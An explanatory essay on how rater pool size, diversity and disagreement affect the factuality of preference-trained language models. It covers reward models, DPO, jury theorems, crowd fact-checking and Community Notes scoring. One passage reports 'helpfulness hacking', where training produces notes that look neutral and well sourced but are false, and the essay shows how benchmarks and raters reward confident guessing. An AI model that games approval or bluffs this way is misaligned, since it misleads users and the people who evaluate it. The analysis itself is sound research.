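# Do more, and more varied, human raters make language models more factual? Pool size, diversity and disagreement in preference training

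## How do people's ratings train a language model, and where do factual errors come from?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Asked for the capital of Italy, a model that has only been pretrained may continue with more quiz questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that one quiz question usually follows another in the training text. Post-training teaches the model to answer instead. Part of that work depends on raters, who read several answers to the same prompt and mark which are better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for using their judgements to change the model.

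Language models also make factual errors, which are false statements about the world or about a source they cite. More raters, or more varied ones, might catch more of these errors and so help train models to make fewer. Whether that works depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: how often the raters' collective verdict on an answer is correct, how much the raters agree with each other, and how factual the trained model's answers are. These can change separately, for reasons that become clear when we follow a single judgement through training.

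### One preference pair, from the rater to the model

Suppose a model gives two answers to the prompt "When did the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapse?" The correct date is 28 December 1879. Answer A states without hedging that the bridge collapsed in a violent storm on 28 December 1878, a plausible mistake because the bridge opened that year. Answer B gives December 1879 but adds that the year may be wrong. A rater who does not know the date picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice (the label) make up a preference pair.

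*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this process at scale to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 comparisons. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because a reward model scored the outputs.

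A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. To connect such numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, if seven in ten raters would choose A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities. OpenAI's researchers therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and no level of reward corresponds to "true".

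Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices probable, by minimising the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the two answers start with equal rewards, the loss is 0.69. Raising A's reward one unit above B's lowers the loss to 0.31. Training raises A's reward relative to B's with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. This strength, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.27 when A leads by one unit, and 0.73 when A trails by one. The pairs whose rewards most contradict their labels therefore have the largest effect on training, and these can easily include pairs with mistaken labels.

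A and B differ in the year, in tone, and in whether they mention a storm, and the label doesn't show which of these differences led to the rater's choice. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns whatever features predict raters' choices. Correct dates will be among those features if raters can check dates, but if they mostly can't, the model will have to rely on others.

Next comes the policy, the language model that is to produce the answers. Developers train it to maximise

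E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. In the second, π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. It also gives the exact solution, in which the ideal policy produces each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

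Suppose the starting model produces B twice as often as A, and seven in ten raters prefer A. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3) to the power 1/β. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 5.4, and A now appears 2.7 times as often as B. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, and B almost never appears. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it can still make a model produce A almost every time when only a moderate majority of raters prefer it.

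Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets to the same place without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy. One awkward term remains, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. For the Tay Bridge pair the loss becomes

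−log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]).

Each DPO update makes A more likely and B less likely, and the change is larger when the model still ranks B above A. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement-learning method on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO simplifies the computation but uses the same labels, so training still favors A over B, the answer with the correct year.

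### Errors that exist before anyone rates anything

Why would a model produce 1878 in the first place? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace many such errors to pretraining. They compare producing text with a seemingly easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half plausible errors, and sort it using the language model's own probabilities, counting a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. They prove that

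error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is also small. Where no pattern separates true dates from false ones, the model must sort them badly, and it will therefore generate errors even if the training text contains none.

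The result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many never appear. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived an earlier form of this consequence in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They found no comparable statistical reason for errors about facts that appear repeatedly.

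The Tay Bridge disaster is well documented, so answer A probably needs another explanation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that a model can follow a more frequent association even when it has the relevant fact. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models to choose between them. Across 2,925 questions, eight model configurations had error rates from 2.5% to 37%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the underlying facts separately. A model would be failing in a similar way if it could give both the year the bridge opened and the year it collapsed, but still put 1878 in answer A. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to models that fit a task poorly (DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK") and to falsehoods in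 the training text.

Tests then encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so developers who tune models to do well on these benchmarks are selecting for guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average and abstaining is the better choice.

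Raters' labels can help with some of these causes but have little effect on others. They are a poor way to supply missing facts, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information about one question, and any set of prompts covers only a small fraction of the facts users ask about. Even teaching new facts directly is risky. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the rate of factual errors and later raised it.

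Labels can select among the answers that a model is already able to produce. Where the training text contains both a popular myth and its correction, raters who recognise the myth can push the model towards the correction, and post-training has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When a model is unsure of a fact, labels can also change whether it states the fact, hedges or declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for pretrained models that stay calibrated, since a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none. InstructGPT suggests that labels can strongly affect hedging. OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility, and the resulting model hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome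 accurately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* names that instruction as a suspected partial cause, but its experiments did not isolate the effect.

### Where human ratings still enter in 2026

Programs have taken over much of the judging for tasks with a checkable result. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and the outcome is the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) says this method is usually used for mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model scores each criterion, and the scores are combined into a single reward. Developers still use preference tuning, but according to *What Broke & Why*, the judge is now more often a network trained to predict human preferences than a human.

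People still take part in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that workers on data platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). Much of the newer demand is for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that doctors, lawyers and engineers now teach and grade models, and that recruiters advertise the $400 rate to civil rights attorneys. A Chinese feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a worker at Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one project, she and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made those answers ideal, spending several hours on each task. On another,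 she scored real conversations for qualities such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. A good deal of human judgement therefore now enters one step earlier, when people write the criteria, and a single rubric may influence far more answers than a rating of one answer does.

The Tay Bridge question has one correct year, so either a person could rate the answer or a program could check it against a reference. A two-page history of the bridge contains dozens of claims, and nobody has a reference answer for all of them. Automatic checking also has the same weakness as the exams if it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, because an honest "I don't know" then scores the same as a wrong date.

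Recent models can still recall many facts without reliably abstaining when they should. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on closed-book factual questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test but only 15th on the part that measures whether a model avoids answering wrongly when it could abstain. Neither result shows what the raters contributed, because these models went through many kinds of training.

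### What "more" and "more varied" can mean

"A larger pool of raters" can refer to three different quantities. Pool size is the number of different people who rate anything in the dataset. Raters per item is the number who judge the same answer or pair. The number of comparisons is the amount of labelled material, regardless of who labelled it. InstructGPT had only about 40 raters and, to save money, usually one rater per comparison, but it had many comparisons, since 33,000 prompts at six or more pairs each imply some 200,000 pairs.

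Suppose a developer can pay for 12,000 judgements. Forty people could label 12,000 pairs once each. Spreading the same work across 4,000 people would reduce the effect of any one person's quirks, but each pair would still get only one judgement. Alternatively, three raters could judge each of 4,000 pairs. This would cover a third as many pairs but make each label more reliable if the raters' mistakes are independent. Averaging their judgements would not remove mistakes that most raters share. Collecting more comparisons from the same people gives a more precise estimate of their preferences, including any preference for confident answers with wrong dates.

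"Diverse" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to demographics (age, sex, country, language), viewpoint (such as political or religious outlook) or knowledge. Only knowledge directly helps raters judge the Tay Bridge pair, and a pool balanced by age and politics may contain nobody who knows when the bridge fell. Demographic variety can add knowledge, since someone from Dundee is more likely to know the date than someone from Denver, but this happens only by chance unless the developer recruits for it. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful outputs. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they were generally told to skip questions that called for expertise they lacked. This is a reasonable way to avoid uninformed labels, but it may leave the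 hardest factual questions without any.

Researchers often report agreement among raters as a sign of quality, and the raw percentage can mislead because some agreement arises by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a choice between two answers that are equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, and κ = (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.45. κ can be slightly lower than this even when raters agree more often. For example, if two raters check answers for factual errors and each flags 10% of them, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers by flagging at random. If they actually agree on 90%, κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18,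 or about 0.44.

Neither calculation uses the correct answer. Two raters who both choose the answer containing 1878 count as agreeing, just as they would if both had chosen the one containing 1879.

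## When does adding raters make a verdict on facts more accurate?

The classic argument for large groups dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each of them is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that the majority is right is then

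P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k above n/2,

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k people are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is above one half, P rises as voters join and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right in 64.8% of cases. Larger groups magnify whatever tendency the individuals have:

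| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 30% of the time | 22% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The Tay Bridge pair, where seven in ten raters prefer the answer with the wrong year, belongs in the bottom row. A single rater picks the answer with the correct date 30% of the time, but a majority of eleven raters picks it only 8% of the time. Adding ten raters would therefore make the label less accurate, even though it would look more trustworthy.

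Developers rarely know p for a particular question. At best they know raters' average accuracy, which can hide questions that most raters get wrong. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four out of five questions, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where most people believe a myth. Their average accuracy is 60%. A majority of 11 is right on 92% of the ordinary questions and 1% of the myths, or 74% overall, which is close to the theorem's figure for 60% raters. A majority of 101 gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the myths wrong, so its accuracy is 80%, not the 98% in the table. Adding more raters of the same kind can't raise it above 80%.

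### How shared mistakes limit a crowd

Averages become more accurate with more raters, much as votes do. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, retell the standard example, in which the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. Nobody guessed it exactly, but the average was only a pound off because the high and low guesses largely cancelled out. Mistakes like these, which differ from rater to rater, are random errors. A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. If everyone had relied on a scale that read 50 pounds too heavy, the average would have been about 50 pounds too high however many people took part.

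Most crowds make both kinds, and the correlation between raters' errors, ρ, measures how much the errors have in common. Let each rating contain an error with variance s², and let any two raters' errors correlate at ρ. The error in the average of n ratings then has variance

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent raters ρ is 0 and the second factor disappears. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent raters who would produce an equally precise average:

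effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.2, ten raters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred to 4.8, and a thousand to 4.98. The limit as more raters are added is 1/ρ, or 5. Going from 100 raters per item to 1,000 would therefore add the equivalent of less than a fifth of one independent rater.

Raters' errors are also correlated in the myth example, even though the raters never confer. If one rater gets a question wrong, the question is more likely to be a myth, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. Here ρ is 1/6, and the formula implies that the average of a hundred raters is about as precise as the average of six independent ones. That precision is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. A majority of five to seven independent raters, each with 60% accuracy, would be right about 70% of the time. The large crowd in the example is right 80%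 of the time because its shared errors all fall on one fifth of the questions.

Variety helps when it lowers ρ. If the hundred raters all come from one group and their errors correlate at 0.2, they are worth 4.8 independent raters. Replacing half of them with people from a second group, whose errors correlate at 0.2 with each other but not at all with those of the first group, raises the figure to 9.3. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, so that errors correlate at −0.1 between the groups, it rises to 17. Political slant can have this effect when one side is too ready to believe a story and the other is too ready to reject it, because averaging cancels some of both errors.

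But if both groups learned the same wrong fact from the same place, the correlation between them is also 0.2, and the hundred raters still count as only 4.8 independent ones. Balancing the pool by politics therefore does little to make the verdict on the Tay Bridge date more accurate. A new group may also be more or less accurate than the old one, which changes p separately from any reduction in ρ.

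### Lay crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the most encouraging results on how accurately and independently real people judge facts. Facebook gave the researchers links to articles that its systems had selected because they dealt with civic or health topics, seemed likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers randomly chose 207 articles from those that made a factual claim in the headline or opening. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated them on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's web domain. Rating an article took about 36 seconds.

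Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles and often disagreed. Their accuracy ratings correlated at r = 0.62 on average. When they had to classify each article as true, misleading, false or impossible to determine, all three agreed on 49.3% of the articles and each chose a different category for 8.7% (kappa = 0.38). The correlation between their accuracy ratings was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the others (0.69).

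The researchers then formed politically balanced crowds of different sizes and compared each crowd's average with the fact-checkers' average. When raters saw the publisher, eight were enough to reach a correlation of 0.58, not significantly different from the 0.62 among the fact-checkers. When they did not see the publisher, it took twelve. With 22 raters who saw the publisher, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

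This comparison favors the crowd somewhat. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd's 0.66 is its correlation with the average of three, which cancels some of the fact-checkers' random error. If every pair of fact-checkers correlates at 0.62, a fourth should correlate with the average of three at about 0.72, so the crowd does a little worse than one more fact-checker would. *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* (Resnick et al., 2021) made a more direct comparison on 374 articles by measuring how well crowds and journalists predicted the ratings of a held-out journalist. Even without doing research, mixed crowds of liberals and conservatives beat a single journalist, though they did less well than the average of two.

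Allen and colleagues also measured how well a crowd could separate true articles from the rest. They used the AUC, the chance that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen article that is not true, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC levelled off with a crowd of about 26, at 0.86 when people saw the publisher and 0.83 when they didn't. It was 0.90 to 0.92 on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, but 0.74 to 0.78 on the 105 where they disagreed.

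The answer key must account for some of the missing accuracy on the disputed articles, since a crowd cannot match a verdict that professionals would not reliably repeat. The unanimous articles are more informative because their answers were about as clear as such answers get, yet the curve still flattened short of 1. Independent random errors would have kept cancelling out as the crowd grew, so lay people most likely shared the errors that remained.

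The make-up of the crowd mattered less than its size. Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking all agreed more with the fact-checkers. Yet at 26 raters, a crowd drawn only from the better half on any of these measures was not significantly more accurate than an ordinary balanced one. Selected crowds did, however, need only about half as many people to reach the same level of agreement. Allen and colleagues' explanation is that less accurate people add noise, but if their mistakes are uncorrelated, the noise cancels out and leaves the signal from the others. They also warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well, which matters for preference data that has only one rater per item.

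*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds performed much worse. The study collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories from ordinary people, and verdicts from professional fact-checkers, within 72 hours of publication. In their account of the project, Sanderson and Tucker report that an individual fact-checker agreed with the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. The most common answer from crowds of randomly chosen or politically balanced people agreed with the fact-checkers less than 63% of the time. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods that combined the answers in more complicated ways reached 68%, just under the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the articles used for that test.

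The raters in the two studies had different tasks. Sanderson and Tucker point out that their stories all came from low-quality publishers, while Facebook's selection included mainstream ones, and that ordinary people judge mainstream news more accurately. Their raters also saw the whole article, not just the headline and opening, and saw it when it was new. Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so the truth was well established. Because the studies differed in all these ways, comparing their results can't show which difference made raters less accurate. In Condorcet's terms, a new story written to deceive probably both lowers p and raises ρ, because the same trick works on many readers and no correction has reached them.

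Allen and colleagues, who reported the more optimistic result, had already tested whether their articles were unusually easy. They repeated the analysis on headlines that researchers had selected for an earlier study, and the crowd did substantially better on those than on Facebook's. They conceded that fast-changing news might give different results. Several of the same researchers still argue in a later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, that aggregated lay judgements work. Sanderson and Tucker also regard crowds as one useful tool among several, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest.

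Rating a chatbot's answer about an obscure person is probably closer to the harder case, because few people have heard the correct answer and there is no well-known correction. Polished wording may also sway many raters in the same direction.

### How Community Notes scores agreement across viewpoints

The social network X runs a much larger experiment in collective fact-checking, called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Algorithms like this, called bridging algorithms, directly address one kind of shared error, the mistakes common to people on the same political side.

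A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the central formula, which predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

μ is the general level of ratings and iᵤ is how generous rater u is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from the pattern of ratings without asking raters about their politics. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, the shared viewpoint raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness score, iₙ, captures approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. Fitting these terms to a table of raters and notes is called matrix factorisation. X's main scorer requires an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some further checks.

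In a made-up example with two notes, μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for every rater, and fᵤ is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones.

- Ninety right-leaning raters all find note A helpful, and ten left-leaning raters all find it unhelpful. A perfect fit needs 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the right and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the left. The solution is iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5.
- Twenty raters from each side judge note B, and on each side sixteen find it helpful and four find it unhelpful. Viewpoint explains nothing, so fₙ = 0 and iₙ = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

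The algorithm also shrinks scores towards zero, so that X doesn't publish a note on the basis of a few early ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, which multiplies the score of a note with k ratings by k/(k + 8.97). Note B's score becomes 0.5 × 40/48.97 = 0.41, just above the threshold, and note A's is about 0.18. X could therefore publish B and would reject A, even though A has 90% approval and B has 80%.

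More ratings can lift a note over the threshold even if the proportions stay the same. With only 20 ratings in the same proportions, note B would score 0.35 and still need more ratings. When Laprevotte refitted the main scorer to X's data, 529,847 notes passed every other check and fell short only on iₙ. About a third of them, 178,783, would clear the threshold if they received enough further ratings like those they already had. Many never will, since 44.3% of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old had received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

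The viewpoint terms remove much of the advantage that a note gets from errors shared by one side, but they don't correct for errors shared by both. If left and right both wrongly believe that the Tay Bridge fell in 1878, a neutral, well-written note that gives that year will earn a high iₙ. The scorer also relies on raters acting independently, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted.

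### Are helpful notes accurate?

In 2025 X began to let outside developers submit notes written by language models, which allowed researchers to test the models on real raters. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran one such system for three months from November 2025. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings in total.

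Human notes reached helpful status more often than AI notes (18.0% against 13.1%). But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and the human notes had far more ratings. Because the scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings, Li and Bakker compared the individual ratings instead. Politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Right-leaning raters scored AI notes only about 0.01 higher.

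They then kept only the raters who had rated every note on a given post and recalculated the scores. These raters modestly preferred the AI notes, which averaged 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes, a statistically significant difference. About 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have reached helpful status, but that difference was not significant.

Raters can tag their verdicts with reasons, which suggest what they liked. They tagged AI notes more often than human notes for good sources (58.2% against 51.2% of favourable ratings) and less often for argumentative or biased language (15.4% against 22.3% of critical ratings). The tag "incorrect", which bears most directly on factual error, appeared in 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes, which is no detectable difference. Li and Bakker used independent ratings of news outlets to confirm that the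 AI writer cited somewhat more reliable ones, which may well make its notes more accurate. But the 42,521 raters judged helpfulness, and nobody in this study checked the notes' claims one by one.

Other researchers have made such checks, mostly on health. A team led by the University of California San Diego took a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Its reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, as ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports. This is strong evidence that notes are accurate on a topic with plentiful, easily cited authoritative sources, but weaker evidence about their accuracy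 on something like a disputed video from the day before.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less favorable results for health notes. It used a language model to judge notes first for relevance and then for correctness. The model disagreed with raters on correctness for 14.0% of the notes that raters had called helpful. Two human experts then studied 89 notes that the model had judged relevant but incorrect. They found claims that the cited source did not support, sources that the note's writer had misread, and conclusions that went too far, all of which could plausibly occur in a note that looks well sourced. The 14.0% is not an error rate, because the experts reviewed only notes that the model had judged incorrect, and some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

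*Fact-check?* (2026) provides an indirect check on general topics. It compares the notes with the verdicts of Grok, X's own chatbot, on 19,042 posts that users had asked it to verify. Among posts that had attracted a critical note, 27.5% of those Grok judged false displayed one, compared with 15.5% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts are a fair guide, raters filtered in the right direction. The notes on posts judged true had drawn more ratings, a median of 79 against 45, so a high number of ratings did not indicate that a note was sound. Some of the displayed notes on these posts were not mistakes, because more than a third addressed matters such as framing or outdated details rather than the central claim.

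The more obvious failure of Community Notes is that it often gives no verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that raters reached a consensus on only 11.5% of notes. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

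*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example from Los Angeles, where a rumour claimed that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor. The governor of California, law-enforcement officials and the Associated Press, whose website had supplied the supposed evidence, all disputed it. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none gained enough agreement to appear. Requiring agreement across viewpoints holds back partisan errors, but it also holds back corrections when one side rejects a well-documented fact. An unpublished note may therefore be wrong or unnecessary, have too few ratings, or be unwelcome to one side.

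### Training a model on the community's ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training a model on ratings from a large and politically varied pool of raters, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would predict how raters with several different viewpoints would each rate a proposed note, rather than which of two answers a rater would choose. A program would combine these predictions into the note's expected helpfulness score, iₙ, and training would use that score as the reward. A note that pleased only one side would then get little reward, because a note like A above scores 0.18 and one like B scores 0.41.

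The main danger, which Li and colleagues acknowledge and call "helpfulness hacking", is that training can produce notes that seem neutral and well supported but are false, if rated helpfulness and accuracy do not line up perfectly. Even a small mismatch could matter. If a false note has a predicted score of 0.42 and an accurate one 0.38, then under the formula for ideal RLHF training with β = 0.01, that difference of 0.04 multiplies the odds of the false note relative to the accurate one by e⁴, or about 55. They also expected models to settle into a bland, inoffensive style. Their suggested remedies include AI assistants that argue for and against a note, so that raters can find its flaws, and rewards for trying new approaches.

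The Community Notes team has come closest to running a trial. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that drafts notes with two models. One is Grok 4.20, working from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, is a version of Grok that the team gave extra post-training on Community Notes data, so that it would write notes like those people had previously found helpful. The team doesn't describe the method in enough detail to tell whether it includes the reward model that Li and colleagues had in mind, but the aim is the same.

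Raters' past verdicts also shape nearly every other step. One model picks out posts that are likely to receive a helpful note. Each writer can produce up to three drafts, and a classifier trained on earlier ratings and outcomes chooses the best. A further customised Grok model, the Helpfulness Rejector, then predicts whether raters will approve the draft, and the system discards it if approval seems unlikely. After publication, another model monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

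This works well by the platform's own measure. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written ones. X also lets AI writers with higher success rates submit more notes, up to 500 a day, which rewards writing what raters like even when the writer's model never trains on ratings.

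We cannot tell from these figures whether the training made CN Grok more factual, because Miller and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately from helpful status, which the system was built to obtain. We also cannot isolate the effect of the training, because the choice of posts, the filtering of drafts and the deletions all raise the success rate too. The filtering could even remove some accurate notes. A model that has learned to predict approval will tend to discard a note like the one about the Los Angeles count, since raters split on such notes whether or not they are correct.

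The system already has part of what a better test needs. On a random 10% of posts, it could submit a note from Grok 4.20 alongside the one from CN Grok when both had passed the filters. Experts could compare the two models' accuracy by checking the facts in those pairs without knowing which model had written which note. To separate the effect of training from that of the instructions, they would also need notes that both models had written from the same prompt.

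## What do raters reward when they cannot check the facts?

Under Condorcet's theorem, enlarging a group improves its verdict only on questions that most of its members would get right. A rater who doesn't know when the Tay Bridge fell, and doesn't look it up, can choose between two answers only by what is visible, such as how sure each one sounds, how long it is, whether it cites a source and whether it agrees with the person who asked. Much of the evidence suggests that many people use these cues in the same way and so make the same errors.

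### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first measured how much factual errors affect an overall score. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. One group of online raters scored each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. The study needed separate groups because looking for errors changes how people score. When the second group also gave overall scores, these followed the error marks more closely than the first group's scores did.

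The researchers then used a regression to predict the first group's scores from the error marks. The regression gave each kind of error a weight, which is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt's content had much smaller ones. Raters may care less about facts than about getting an answer, but they may also have missed the errors, since a false date is harder to spot than a refusal. Raters agreed most on refusals (0.94 on a chance-corrected scale) and least on factual errors (0.64), and unreliable marks pull a regression weight towards zero.

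A second experiment tested whether tone affects people's ability to spot errors. The researchers told models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Raters did not see these instructions. The researchers also checked 300 of the outputs carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, raters and researchers found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

| Tone of the text | Raters | Researchers |
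|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the three kinds of text in the opposite order from the researchers. A developer who relied on the raters would conclude that assertive texts are the most accurate and train the model to write more of them. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that raters caught at best about 57% of the errors in cautious texts, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones.

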